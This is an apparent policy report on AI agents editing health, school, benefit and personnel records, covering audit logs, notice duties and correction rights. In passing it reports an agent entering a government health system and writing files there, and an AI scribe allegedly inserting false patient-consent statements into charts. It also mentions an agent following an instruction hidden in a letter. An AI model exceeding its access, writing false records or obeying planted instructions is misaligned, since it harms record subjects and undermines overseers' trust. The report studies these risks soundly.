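Whether a log is independent enough also depends on who is relying on it. Zhao accepts a log kept by another team in the same organisation, which is enough for a hospital that wants to check its vendor's agent. It is not enough for a patient who sues the hospital, because the hospital controls both the agent's log and the chart's. An outside body could hold a daily fingerprint of the logs, which would expose later edits but not events that the hospital never logged. The patient's best independent evidence may be a pharmacy's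 copy of a prescription or a letter that quotes the old value. Institutions should expect their records to be compared with such documents and save an exact copy of whatever they send out.

### What fuller logs cost

Storage is the weakest objection to saving every tool reply. At 27 tool calls per task and 10,000 characters per reply, as in PhysicianBench, the replies would take up to 270 kilobytes per task. An agency whose agent makes 200,000 edits a year, each as a separate task, would need about 54 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Audio and screen recordings would need far more space, but most disputes don't require them.

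Connecting the logs takes more work than storing them. Sussdorff needed about an hour to plan the change with an AI agent and a day to build it, in a product that already used FHIR. Guda and colleagues had to alter every tool the lender's agents used, because none of them accepted a case number. An older benefit system could be even harder to change. Requiring these fields before buying an agent takes much less work than adding them afterwards.

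**Staff surveillance** is a more serious problem. A log that records when a caseworker opened a proposal and when she approved it can expose two-second approvals. But managers can use the same times to rank staff, or to discipline a caseworker whose workload left her two seconds per case. Logged prompts can expose staff too, since a teacher who asks an agent to "be strict with this one, he always has an excuse" may not expect the principal to read it. Staff who fear the log have a reason to use an unapproved chatbot on their phones, which leaves the institution with no log of that work.

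In Germany, works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Institutions elsewhere could show similar restraint by using individual times only to investigate disputed entries and otherwise reporting only office-wide totals. Those totals would still reveal an office where nobody reads the proposals. But the names of the requester and approver have to stay in the log, because without them it would not serve its main purpose for record subjects.

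Logging creates **new data about the record subject**, which may be the hardest risk to control. HL7 warns that prompts can contain patient data and need protection. If an agent reads a psychiatric note while looking for a new address, and the log saves the agent's full input, the log now holds a copy of the note, perhaps where IT staff or the vendor can read it. The log also keeps wrong values that someone has since corrected, so a false diabetes diagnosis that a patient had removed could resurface when a later agent searches the logs.

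Institutions can avoid much of this copying. HL7's format allows a provenance record to point to the exact version of a document in the chart, so the chart's access rules still apply. The log can also store fingerprints of each tool's inputs and outputs instead of the text, as Guda and colleagues propose in a reference design. A fingerprint can show that a document is the one the agent read, but it can't recreate a deleted document, so the institution must also keep the original. Zhao recommends that the independent log hold only the fields needed to check a claim, with limits on access and retention.

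How long an institution should keep audit data depends on the field that was edited. A log of who changed a final grade should last as long as the transcript, since an employer may question the grade decades later. The institution could delete the agent's full input much sooner, perhaps once the deadline for disputing the entry has passed, provided the person knew about the entry in time to dispute it.

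## What the person is told

A log entry is of little use to someone who doesn't know it exists. The law requires institutions to give four kinds of notice: a general description of how they use records, a statement that AI is involved, a warning before the person loses something, and a report after a data breach. Institutions don't have to disclose in any of these notices that an agent changed a particular field.

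### General notices

FERPA requires schools to inform parents and adult students of their rights every year. The notice must cover the rights to inspect the records, to ask for amendments, to consent to some disclosures and to complain to the Department of Education, according to *What must an educational agency or institution include in its annual notification?* in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. According to NCES, the department's statistics centre, schools don't have to notify each family individually as long as they put the notice where families are likely to see it.

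If a school shares records with school officials, the notice must also give the school's criteria for who counts as one. A phrase such as "contractors who perform services for the school" is probably enough to cover an agent's vendor, but a parent reading it would be unlikely to guess that software proposes marks.

HIPAA's notice of privacy practices reaches people more directly. Most hospitals and doctors must give it to patients by their first treatment and, except in an emergency, try to get a signature for it, according to HHS's *privacy practices for protected health information*. The notice must describe the patient's rights to amend the record and to get an accounting of disclosures, according to the rules reproduced in *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* by the law firm Bricker Graydon. A hospital must revise the notice when it materially changes its privacy practices. Starting to use an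 agent may well not count as a material change, because the notice describes purposes such as treatment and payment, which stay the same.

Federal agencies publish notices about their systems of records in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Each notice gives the system's name and location, the categories of people in it and the routine uses of the data, according to ACUS's *Privacy Act*, a guide by a federal body that studies how agencies work. Very few of the people in the files will read these notices. They are more useful to lawyers and journalists, who can spot a new system and ask questions about it. But an agency may not have to publish a new notice when an AI agent edits records in an existing system.

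The GDPR requires more detail. When an institution collects data from a person, Article 13 requires it to tell them its purposes and legal basis, the recipients or categories of recipients, and their rights. When the data comes from another source, Article 14 requires the institution to also disclose the source and the categories of data, usually within a month. In a 2024 case about Hungarian Covid certificates (C-169/23), the EU's Court of Justice treated data that an authority generates itself as covered by Article 14 too. A diagnosis code that an agent derives from a hospital letter could therefore require a notice.

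The exceptions are wide. An institution can skip the notice if the person already has the information, if giving it would take disproportionate effort, or if a law expressly provides for obtaining the data and protects the person's interests. Even when an institution gives notice, Article 14 requires it to name only the category of data. A letter that mentions "health data" can comply without telling a man who doesn't have diabetes that his chart says he does.

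### Notice that AI is involved

Newer laws require institutions to disclose the use of AI itself, though several have not started to apply.

| Law | Who must be told, and what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | People affected by decisions that a high-risk system makes or helps to make; workers and their representatives before use at work | Applies from December 2, 2027 |
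| California rules on automated decisions | People facing a significant decision, before a business uses the technology | Businesses must comply by January 1, 2027 |
| California AB 3030 | Patients who receive clinical messages written by generative AI | In force since January 2025 |
| Texas SB 1188 | Patients whose practitioner uses AI for diagnostic purposes | In force since September 2025 |
| Colorado's AI law | People facing an important decision that automated technology influences | Starts in January 2027 |

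Colorado passed its original law in 2024, postponed its start date from February to June 2026, and replaced it with a narrower law before the original took effect.

Article 26 imposes the broadest duty here because it covers systems that only assist with a decision, so it still applies when a human signs off. But it won't apply to software outside the high-risk category, such as most medical scribes or a standalone program that copies wages from pay stubs. Another part of the Act, already in force, requires chatbots to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, but this doesn't help a record subject, because the agent deals with the caseworker.

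Under several other laws, human review removes the requirement to give notice. AB 3030 exempts a message that a licensed health professional has read and reviewed. California's rules on automated decisions apply only if the technology replaces human judgment, or nearly does. A business can avoid them by having someone who understands the output, weighs it with other information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules also exclude public agencies and nonprofits, so they don't cover a state school or a county benefit office. The GDPR requires specific information about automated decisions only if they fall under Article 22, which doesn't apply when a person genuinely makes the decision.

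The reasoning is that a reviewed decision is a human one. But the institution itself judges whether its review is good enough, and the evidence on sign-off suggests it will often rate that review too highly. So a household may get neither careful review nor a notice.

Most of these duties also concern messages or decisions, so an agent can add a diagnosis to a chart without triggering them. In Texas, an AI scribe that only writes up visits may fall outside SB 1188. It could still come under HB 149, which since January 2026 has required disclosure when AI is used in relation to a health service.

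Some patients have sued over the lack of notice. Paubox, which sells secure email to healthcare providers, describes a proposed class action that three Californians filed in April 2026 against Sutter Health and MemorialCare. The plaintiffs allege that an AI scribe from the company Abridge recorded their visits and sent the audio to outside systems, and that nobody clearly told them. The suit relies mostly on older laws about recording and medical confidentiality. The complaint in an earlier suit against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego also alleges that charts incorrectly stated that patients had consented. If that is true, a hospital that checked its charts to see whether it had informed its patients would have got the wrong answer.

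### Notice before a loss

The strongest American duty to give notice comes from welfare law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New Yorkers who had lost their benefits, or were about to, argued that they had a constitutional right to be heard first. The Supreme Court agreed, and also required "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons" for the proposed termination, so that people would know what to answer.

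The Court found no fault with New York City's existing notice, which combined a letter, sent seven days ahead, with a personal conversation with a caseworker. It thought this combination was probably the most effective way to communicate with recipients. An office that uses an agent to update cases and draft letters may well drop the conversation, and recipients would then have only the letter to rely on.

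SNAP rules now require a state to give a household at least ten days' notice before reducing or ending its benefits during the approved period. The notice must explain the proposed action and the reason for it in plain language, provide a contact, and state the household's right to a hearing. Medicaid also generally requires ten days' notice, with the specific reasons for the action and the regulation that supports it.

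Neither programme requires the letter to mention an agent, and the reason given for the decision may be too vague to reveal an error. If the mother whose two-weekly pay an agent entered as weekly reads only "Your income is over the limit", she has nothing to check and may assume that the limit has changed. "We counted $2,580 a month, based on $600 paid every week" would show her the mistake.

Courts have sometimes required this kind of detail. Idaho used a formula to set budgets for Medicaid recipients with developmental disabilities, and many received letters that listed a lower amount but gave no specific reason for the cut. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld an order that blocked the reductions, because people could not contest a cut without knowing the reason for it.

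The dismissed health workers are another example of how useful the underlying data can be. Federal layoff rules required their notices to include their recent performance ratings. Without that requirement, they might not have learned that the ratings looked wrong.

Even benefit programmes don't always have to give advance notice. When a SNAP household applies to renew at the end of its approved period, the state can refuse without ten days' warning, although it must send a denial. A wrong income entered at renewal therefore affects the household sooner than the same error would have two months earlier. Outside benefit programmes, the law mostly doesn't require advance notice. A US employer must give a worker a copy of a background check company's report before relying on it, but not before relying on its own personnel file. FERPA doesn't require a school to warn a student before lowering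 a grade, and HIPAA doesn't require a hospital to warn a patient before adding a diagnosis.

### Notice after a faulty change

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes accidental alteration (EUR-Lex). An institution that becomes aware of a breach must notify the data protection authority, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. A false heart disease diagnosis, or a wrong income figure that stops a family's food benefits, could easily pose a high risk.

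However, the alteration has to result from "a breach of security". Security has clearly failed if an agent edits a file because it followed an instruction that someone hid in a letter. But if an agent with valid access misreads a pay stub, nobody has bypassed a control, and the institution can call the error ordinary inaccurate data. A critic could answer that, under Article 32, security measures should address accidental alteration, so letting an agent edit income fields unchecked was itself a security failure.

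The institution probably has the better argument about a single misreading, since otherwise every clerk's typo would be a breach too. The critic's argument is stronger when an agent alters hundreds of files that a simple cap would have protected. Institutions should decide which errors count as breaches before such an incident, because 72 hours leaves little time for a legal debate.

An institution need not tell people about a high-risk breach if it has since made sure that the risk is no longer likely to materialise. That makes sense for a wrong entry that staff fixed before anyone used it, but less so if another hospital has copied the entry, which the first hospital may not know.

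These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that institutions notify authorities only of high-risk breaches, and within 96 hours. The threshold for telling the person would stay at high risk. But authorities can order an institution to inform people about a breach that the institution judged less serious, and under the proposal they would hear of fewer such breaches. The member states agreed their own negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the next step was negotiations among the EU institutions.

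HIPAA defines a breach as acquiring, accessing, using or disclosing health information in a way that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy (eCFR, *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, 2009). The definition doesn't list alteration, and it excludes unintentional access or use by staff who act in good faith and within their authority, provided no improper use or disclosure follows.

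Suppose an agent files Maria's HIV test in Anna's chart, and Anna reads the result on the patient portal. The hospital has disclosed Maria's information, so HIPAA normally requires it to notify Maria within 60 days. Anna's chart now contains a false HIV result, but HIPAA doesn't entitle her to a breach notice because nobody has disclosed any information about her. If hospital staff find the mistake before Anna does, the hospital may not have to notify either patient.

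Governments can also wait a long time for such news. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reported that OpenAI told Australia in September 2026 about an agent that had entered a government health statistics system nearly three months earlier and, according to the prime minister, written files there.

### Letting people see the log

An institution could also let people look at the log themselves. This avoids sending letters, and it helps people who already suspect something.

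Estonia's data tracker, on the national government portal, has for years shown residents which public body has used their data, when and for what purpose. It covers only databases that have joined it, and it was built mainly to expose snooping. A resident may learn that the unemployment office processed her record on Tuesday, but not that it changed the income listed there.

The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation, will similarly let patients see who accessed their electronic health data through the official services for health professionals, when, and which data. Patients can also get automatic notifications, and the information must stay available for at least three years. These rights start in 2029 for the first kinds of data, such as patient summaries and prescriptions. They too cover access rather than edits. An agent that changes a chart inside one hospital's own system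 may never appear in the list.

Europeans already have a more limited right under Article 15 of the GDPR. In the *Pankki S* case (C-579/21, 2023), a man who had been an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data. He asked who had done so, when and why. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes. He was entitled to the names of employees who had followed the bank's instructions only if he needed the names to exercise his rights and the employees' own rights were taken into account.

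The case was about reading data, but altering data is processing too, so the same reasoning should apply to edits. The ruling protects employees' privacy, and an AI agent has none, so an institution could reveal that an agent made an entry while withholding the caseworker's name. The court has also held, in *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21, 2023), that people can usually demand to know who received their data, not just the categories of recipients. That should let a patient find out which AI company received the chart.

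In 2011 HHS proposed a stronger right for patients in the United States. They could have requested an "access report" naming everyone who had opened their electronic records in the previous three years, with the date, the time and, where available, whether the person had created, modified or deleted something. It was the only one of these schemes designed to show edits. Hospitals objected that their systems couldn't produce such reports without great expense, that few patients requested even the existing accounting, and that naming staff could expose them to harassment. HHS announced in 2018 that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

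The objection to naming staff is weaker today for edits made by agents, since a report could list "charting agent" and leave out the nurse. Reports may also cost less to produce now that hospitals have better logs. But a list with thousands of lines is no substitute for a notice, because most people won't look at it until something has gone wrong.

### Whether each agent edit deserves a notice

When a clerk types a diagnosis code into a chart, nobody writes to the patient. Anyone proposing a duty to tell people about every agent edit would therefore need a reason to treat the agent more strictly than the clerk.

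When a clerk makes an entry, the person it describes often learns about it informally. For example, the clerk asks a mother how often she gets paid, hears "every two weeks" and types it in, so she knows roughly what the file contains. An agent that works overnight from scanned documents removes this conversation. If the mother calls a month later, no one in the office will remember the case.

Correlated errors are an even better reason to notify people. Suppose an agent misreads one employer's pay stubs for 250 households, and each household that gets a notice has only a 1% chance of noticing the mistake and complaining. The chance that at least one complains is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. If the agency takes that complaint seriously and searches for similar entries, it can fix all 250. If the 250 errors were unrelated typing mistakes, the same notices would bring in two or three complaints,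 and each would lead to one corrected file. So even notices that nearly everyone ignores can expose a faulty agent. Early complaints are especially valuable because agents can repeat a mistake quickly.

The first argument against notifying people is fatigue. A week in hospital can add hundreds of entries to a chart, and a patient who gets a message about each will soon delete them unread, including the one about the invented allergy. Notices also cost money. At a dollar a letter, an agency that posts one for each of 200,000 edits a year would spend $200,000, plus the cost of answering calls. Letters can also put people at risk, for example if a violent partner opens one that mentions an injury.

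The other main objection is that a signed entry belongs to the human who signed it. A doctor who dictates to a secretary doesn't tell the patient who typed the letter, and a doctor who corrects and signs an agent's draft is arguably in the same position. If patients got a warning about every such note, they might distrust accurate entries and learn nothing about the doctor's own mistakes.

As with sign-off in general, this objection is convincing only where the signer knows the facts independently. Per-edit notice also has a problem that its supporters tend to overlook. It tells people about an agent's edits, but they need to know about harmful errors whoever makes them. Yvonne Spain Light lost her health cover after staff coded her as dead, and she needed a notice just as much as she would have if an agent had chosen the code.

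A person is therefore probably not owed notice of every agent edit, but they have a stronger claim to notice of any edit that can directly deprive them of something important, whoever made it. Agents make these notices more urgent because they remove the conversation and let one fault affect many people, but a minor correction, such as to a postcode, still doesn't call for a letter.

### A proposal based on stakes and reversibility

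An institution could decide when to notify the person by considering how much harm a wrong value in their record could do and how easily the institution could undo that harm.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | No message, but the change is visible to anyone who looks | Include it in the next regular statement |
| **High stakes** | Message at once | Notice before the change takes effect, or immediate confirmation if it can't wait |

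Each message would give the old value, the new value, the document the change was based on and a way to object. If an agent made the entry, the message would also mention this, so the person knows that a human may not have compared the new value closely with the document.

If the agency with 200,000 edits a year serves 50,000 households, notifying them of every edit would mean an average of four letters per household a year. If only 8,000 of those edits cut or end a benefit, limiting notice to them would reduce the average to about one letter every six years. SNAP already requires most of those letters, so the main extra work would be adding the figure and its source.

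If an agent changes a student's mark for one essay, a label in the gradebook would be enough, because the mark is usually easy to correct and students tend to look at their marks anyway. A final grade is harder to correct once the school has sent the transcript or awarded the scholarship to someone else, so the student should see the change a few days before it becomes official. An edit can become hard to undo overnight, when a deadline passes, so the software needs access to the school's calendar. An agent can also change students' grades without changing any individual mark, by raising the cut-off for a B. The software must therefore notify students whenever their result changes, wherever in the system the change came from.

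An invented allergy in the record could keep a patient from getting the right treatment, and deleting a real penicillin allergy could kill them. The hospital should save a new allergy immediately rather than wait ten days, because the patient might be given the drug tonight. Someone should then ask the patient before they leave, "We've recorded an allergy to aspirin. Is that right?" The hospital can usually wait for the patient's answer before deleting an allergy.

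A patient may be unconscious or may not remember a childhood reaction, so the patient's answer can't be the only check. Notifying patients of changes also fails if the agent omits an allergy or records it in someone else's chart. The patient with the allergy isn't asked about it because their chart hasn't changed, though in the second case the other patient gets a puzzling question. Giving patients a printed list of all their recorded allergies at the end of each visit would catch more of these omissions than notifying them of changes.

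The proposal best fits changes to an income field. The mother would get a notice before the state cut her payments, because repaying her later wouldn't undo a month of missed meals. Unlike the current rules, the proposal would also give her notice at renewal, provided the state could keep paying her in the meantime.

The opposite error, an overpayment that she may have to repay, is harder to handle because no law treats a higher benefit as an adverse action. The agency should tell her the new figure without delaying the payment, and explain that she could owe money if the figure is wrong. Some people will keep quiet and take the money, but others would much rather avoid the debt.

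All of these messages depend on correct contact details. If an agent changes the mother's address to that of another client with the same name, every later notice goes to a stranger, and the ten days pass without her knowing. Institutions should therefore treat contact details as high stakes, even though the table would class an address as low stakes and easy to undo. They should confirm any change through the old address or phone number as well as the new one, as many banks already do.

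## How a person can see, correct and contest an entry

In July 2025, Jose Saucedo had a routine exam at a San Diego clinic that belongs to the hospital group Sharp HealthCare. In his notes from the visit, he later found a statement that staff had told him about an audio recording and that he had consented to it. He says neither happened. He sued Sharp that November in a proposed class action. The suit alleges that Abridge, the AI scribe that recorded the visit, inserted such statements into charts automatically, and it estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients (de Marco, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*).

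Sharp has declined to comment on Saucedo's allegations. According to his suit, the clinic apologised when he complained, acknowledged the recording, and said that the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent* reports that, according to the complaint, Sharp also offered to remove or modify the note. Saucedo is still asking for his records to be amended, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. The case was open when EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* compared it with the April 2026 suit against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, and no court is known to have ruled on whether the entry was false. Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio now faces a similar suit, which it strongly disputes, according to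 Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*.

This disputed entry should be easier to settle than most because it concerns a single event, with at least two people in the room. The recording might show whether anyone asked for consent, although Saucedo had wanted Sharp and Abridge to delete it.

CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), written for California doctors, suggests recording consent with the line "AI scribe explained; patient verbally consented/declined", which requires the clinician to choose between "consented" and "declined". If software fills in "consented" every time, the line shows that the software was running but not that the patient agreed. UC San Diego Health told Sisson, in *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, that it gets verbal consent at each visit and written consent once a year, so there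 is at least a document with the patient's signature.

### Seeing the entry and its source

A person has to see an entry before disputing it. FERPA gives schools up to 45 days to let a student inspect a record, and the GDPR gives institutions a month, or three for complex requests. Patients in the United States often wait less, because a federal rule that took effect in 2021 requires providers to make clinical notes available electronically for free, with limited exceptions. Steve O'Neill and Catherine DesRoches write in *Electronic Health Record Evolution* (AMA Journal of Ethics, 2025) that health care organisations used to make access so difficult that few patients saw their records.

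Seeing the entry may not be enough to show that it is wrong. At the end of a video visit, Gail Renee Raphael's doctor at the Vancouver Clinic in Washington state withdrew from treating her. Raphael asked for the recording that the clinic's AI scribe had made of the visit. State law entitles patients to their health information within 15 working days, but exempts information that a provider compiled solely for administrative purposes. On August 7, 2026, a trial judge ruled that this exemption covered the recording, as Henry reports in *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The American Medical Association had supported the clinic, arguing that a recording is like dictation or handwritten notes and that only the final note contains the doctor's professional judgment.

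The comparison is fair when a doctor rewrites the draft, but less convincing when the doctor files it unchanged, as with about one note in seven at the University of California, Davis, because the software has then written the note from the audio and the doctor has only signed it. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, and Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* suggests that more such disputes may follow. A European patient would probably get a copy of the recording, since the GDPR's right of access covers personal data even if the clinic considers it administrative.

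But the recording has to exist when the patient asks. UCSF Health, for example, permanently deletes its scribe recordings within 30 days. HIPAA gives a hospital 60 days to answer a request to amend a record, so a hospital with this policy could delete the best evidence before deciding the request. Hospitals should stop the deletion as soon as a patient disputes a note, and patients would be wise to ask for this in writing.

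### The procedures and what follows a refusal

| Procedure | Time limit | Main grounds for refusal | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERPA amendment | "Reasonable time" | The record is accurate and not misleading, or the student is contesting a judgment | Hearing, then a statement in the file |
| HIPAA amendment | 60 days, plus 30 if the hospital explains the delay | The entry is accurate and complete, or someone else created it | Statement of disagreement, complaint to HHS |
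| Privacy Act amendment | Acknowledgement in 10 working days, then a prompt decision | The record is accurate, relevant, timely and complete | Appeal within the agency, statement, federal court |
| GDPR rectification | One month, plus two for complex requests | The data are accurate for their purpose, or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive | Data protection authority or court |
| Illinois personnel file law | None for corrections | The employer doesn't agree | Statement attached to the disputed part |
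| SNAP fair hearing | Decision within 60 days of the request | The household asked too late or the figure is right | Usually a state court |

A school that refuses to amend a record must offer the student a hearing. One of the school's own officials can run it if that official has no direct interest in the outcome. The student can bring a lawyer at their own expense, and the school must base its written decision only on the evidence from the hearing. A student who loses can add a statement to the record, and the school must include it whenever it discloses the contested part.

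A FERPA hearing can correct a B that was recorded as an F, but it can't decide whether the essay deserved a B. An agent makes this distinction harder to apply. If a teacher tells an agent to enter 17 points and it enters 12, the student has a simple case. If a grading tool proposes 12 and the teacher submits it without reading the essay, the student could argue that the record is misleading because the score appears to be the teacher's judgment when it is the software's. The school could answer that the teacher adopted the score by submitting it. The school would probably win because FERPA doesn't set a standard for how carefully teachers must grade. The student would then have to use the school's grade appeal process, if it has one.

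Hospitals can refuse to amend an entry that another provider created, unless the patient has reason to believe that provider is no longer available. If a false diagnosis has spread to other providers' records, the patient may have to go from one records office to the next to correct it. A hospital shouldn't be able to use this rule to refer patients to the vendor of its own AI agent, because the agent writes on the hospital's behalf.

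Even when a hospital agrees to correct a record, it doesn't have to delete anything. HIPAA only requires it to identify the affected entries and attach or link the correction. O'Neill and DesRoches explain that a signed note is a legal document, which clinicians may alter only in rare cases, such as when it is in the wrong patient's chart. They normally add an addendum instead, which preserves the original as evidence and works well enough for a doctor who reads to the end. But an agent that retrieves the original paragraph without the addendum will copy the error again. Structured entries are safer in this respect because FHIR lets a hospital mark a diagnosis or allergy as "entered in error", and other software can be built to ignore entries marked this way.

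If the hospital refuses to correct an entry, the patient can file a statement of disagreement. The hospital may write a rebuttal, and it includes both documents when it later discloses the entry. HIPAA doesn't provide a hearing before anyone outside the hospital.

Federal agencies face a stricter check, because a person who loses an appeal within the agency can ask a federal court to decide afresh whether the record should change. Courts generally won't let people use this route to reargue a judgment, such as whether a supervisor should have given a rating of 5. The dismissed health workers instead allege a factual error, saying their notices listed ratings they never received.

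**Private employers** in the United States follow state law on personnel files, and many states give workers no right even to see theirs. Illinois lets a worker attach a statement to the file if the employer won't agree to a correction. In Massachusetts a worker can also go to court to remove information that the employer knew or should have known was false. California employers must give employees a copy of their file within 30 days of a request, and the state's consumer privacy law separately requires larger businesses to answer correction requests within 45 days, which they can extend to 90.

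Benefit offices have the most useful procedure for someone who is about to lose money. A SNAP household has 90 days to ask for a hearing and can do so by phone. If it asks within the notice period, usually ten days, its benefits continue at the old level until the decision or the end of the approved period. If it loses, it may have to repay the benefits it received while waiting, which probably discourages some people with good cases. The household can read its case file before the hearing, bring a friend or a lawyer, and question witnesses. The hearing official must not have taken part in the original decision.

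The mother is paid every two weeks, but an agent entered her pay as weekly. She could win a hearing by showing two consecutive pay stubs dated 14 days apart. A sensible office would correct the figure when she calls, without a hearing. If Medicaid has also used the wrong income, she may need to request a separate hearing there.

### Who can vouch for an agent's entry

In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court gave welfare recipients the right to confront and cross-examine adverse witnesses. If a caseworker entered a mother's income after a phone call, the mother's representative can ask the caseworker what she said. But if an agent took the income from a scan overnight, nobody at the hearing knows more about the entry than the screen shows. Asking the model why it recorded the income as weekly doesn't help, because it will generate a new explanation that may be unrelated to how it made the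 entry.

The pay stub and the logs therefore have to serve as evidence in place of the witness. If the agency can't produce them, it has no evidence for its figure, and the person's own account should normally prevail. California's privacy regulations contain a limited version of this rule, under which a person's assertion that information is wrong may be enough when the business is not the source of the information and has no documents to support it.

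Extending that rule to every undocumented agent entry would tempt some people to dispute true entries. A student might dispute a genuine F after the school has thrown away the exam. The school can prevent this by keeping the exam until the deadline for complaints has passed. Medical entries need more caution, since a patient's memory can't be the only check. If a patient denies a penicillin allergy, the hospital should mark the entry as disputed and test for the allergy before anyone removes the entry.

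Under the GDPR, institutions must be able to demonstrate that they comply with the duty of accuracy, but a person who requests a correction may still have to supply some proof. The EU's Court of Justice considered how much in *Deldits* (C-247/23, 2025). Hungary had registered an Iranian refugee, a transgender man, as female, and refused to correct the entry because he hadn't proved that he had undergone surgery. The court held that an authority may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence reasonably required to show an error, and that proof of surgery went beyond this. By the same reasoning, a clinic could ask a man who disputes a diabetes diagnosis for a recent blood test, but it presumably couldn't make him identify the software fault that put the diagnosis in his chart.

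Article 18 of the GDPR also lets a person who contests the accuracy of their data have its use restricted while the institution checks it. The institution can still store the data but, with some exceptions, cannot otherwise use it. A disputed income figure, for example, could not justify a cut in benefits during the check. This protection works only if every program stops using data flagged as restricted, and an agent that reads the field through an older interface may never receive the flag.

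### Whether an inference can be inaccurate

Some entries, such as a pay frequency, are either right or wrong. Agents also record conclusions, such as "probable coronary artery disease" or "weak grasp of the sources", which an institution can defend as opinions.

*Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017) gives the best European guidance on when a person can have an entry corrected. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. This didn't entitle him to correct his wrong answers, because accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and the purpose of an exam is to record what the candidate knew that day. But the court said the data would be inaccurate if, for example, someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts or lost some of the answers, or if the comments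 didn't accurately record the examiner's assessment.

The last example applies to an agent that drafts feedback. If the agent writes that a student shows a weak grasp of the sources but the teacher does not think so, the comment misstates the teacher's assessment, and the student can ask for a correction. If the teacher has read the comment and agrees with it, the comment is accurate in the court's sense, even if the student finds it unfair.

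It is less clear what happens when no human has formed a view. Suppose an HR agent records an 80% chance that an employee will resign, and the employee has no intention of leaving. A manager who reads that number will take it as information about the employee, so it is not enough for the institution to say that it accurately records what the model calculated. An unlabelled estimate in a personnel file is arguably incomplete at best, and Article 16 lets people complete incomplete data, including with a statement of their own. It will often be easier to contest the inputs. If the agent counted a colleague's absences as the employee's, the input is plainly wrong, and the institution can hardly justify keeping a score that depends on it.

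American procedures are cruder but have much the same result. They mostly correct facts rather than judgments, so a person can remove a false symptom more easily than the diagnosis an agent derived from it.

### The right to an explanation

People can contest an inference more effectively if they know how the institution reached it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority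 or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

That kind of explanation would suit the mother's case well. "With an income of $1,290 instead of $2,580, you would receive $299 a month" shows her the figure and what depends on it without requiring her to understand the model.

However, this right belongs to the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, so people can lose it if a caseworker genuinely reviews the decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills the gap by letting people ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and what the main elements of that decision were, even if a human made it. In practice, they probably can't rely on it until the high-risk rules begin in December 2027. Institutions should take the explanation from their logs instead of asking the model for one afterwards.

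### Copies in other hands

Correcting an entry doesn't change the copies an institution has already sent to others. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, the institution must report the correction to everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and must name these recipients if the person asks. HIPAA requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to inform the people the patient names, and anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it in a way that harms the patient. A hospital that receives this notice must amend its own copy.

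The Privacy Act requires an agency to pass corrections on to the recipients listed in its accounting of disclosures, which does not include the agency's own employees. FERPA has no comparable requirement, so a student who gets an F changed to a B may have to write to every college and employer that already has the old transcript.

None of these rules deals well with copies that an agent has reworded. A summary that describes a patient as "diabetic with cardiac risk" contains the false diagnosis, but a search for the original code won't find it. Somebody has to read the chart to find the error, unless the summary has a provenance record that lists the diagnosis among its inputs.

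### How many people find errors, and how many fix them

A 2020 survey that O'Neill and DesRoches cite covered about 23,000 people who had read at least one of their notes at three US health systems. Roughly 20% reported material errors in their records, and almost half of those patients considered the errors serious. Of the errors that patients called very serious, 6.5% were notes that seemed to belong to somebody else. Nobody checked the reports for accuracy, and people who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. Some patients will have objected to a correct diagnosis, and others must have missed errors, particularly omissions. The survey also predates the spread of AI scribes, so it can serve only as a baseline.

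Formal corrections are far rarer. *Patient-initiated electronic health record amendment requests* (Hanauer, Preib and colleagues, 2014) examined seven years of requests at the University of Michigan's health system and found 818 from 181 patients. The hospital approved about half of the requests. Only around 0.2% of the patients who had asked for a copy of their chart went on to request an amendment. The two studies covered different people at different times, so the gap between 20% and 0.2% doesn't measure how many errors survive. Many patients presumably mention a mistake at the next visit and the doctor fixes it. An amendment count is almost useless as a measure of accuracy, so a hospital that reports few requests hasn't shown that its agent makes few mistakes.

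People also rarely appeal decisions in benefit programmes. Federal inspectors found that people in privately run Medicaid plans appealed only 11% of refusals to approve treatment in advance in 2019, and that the plans reversed 36% of the appealed refusals. Those disputes are more often about medical need than about an error in a record. But if people contested wrong entries at the same rate, an agency whose staff missed 200 errors a year in review would receive challenges to 22 of them.

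### Standing for the person affected

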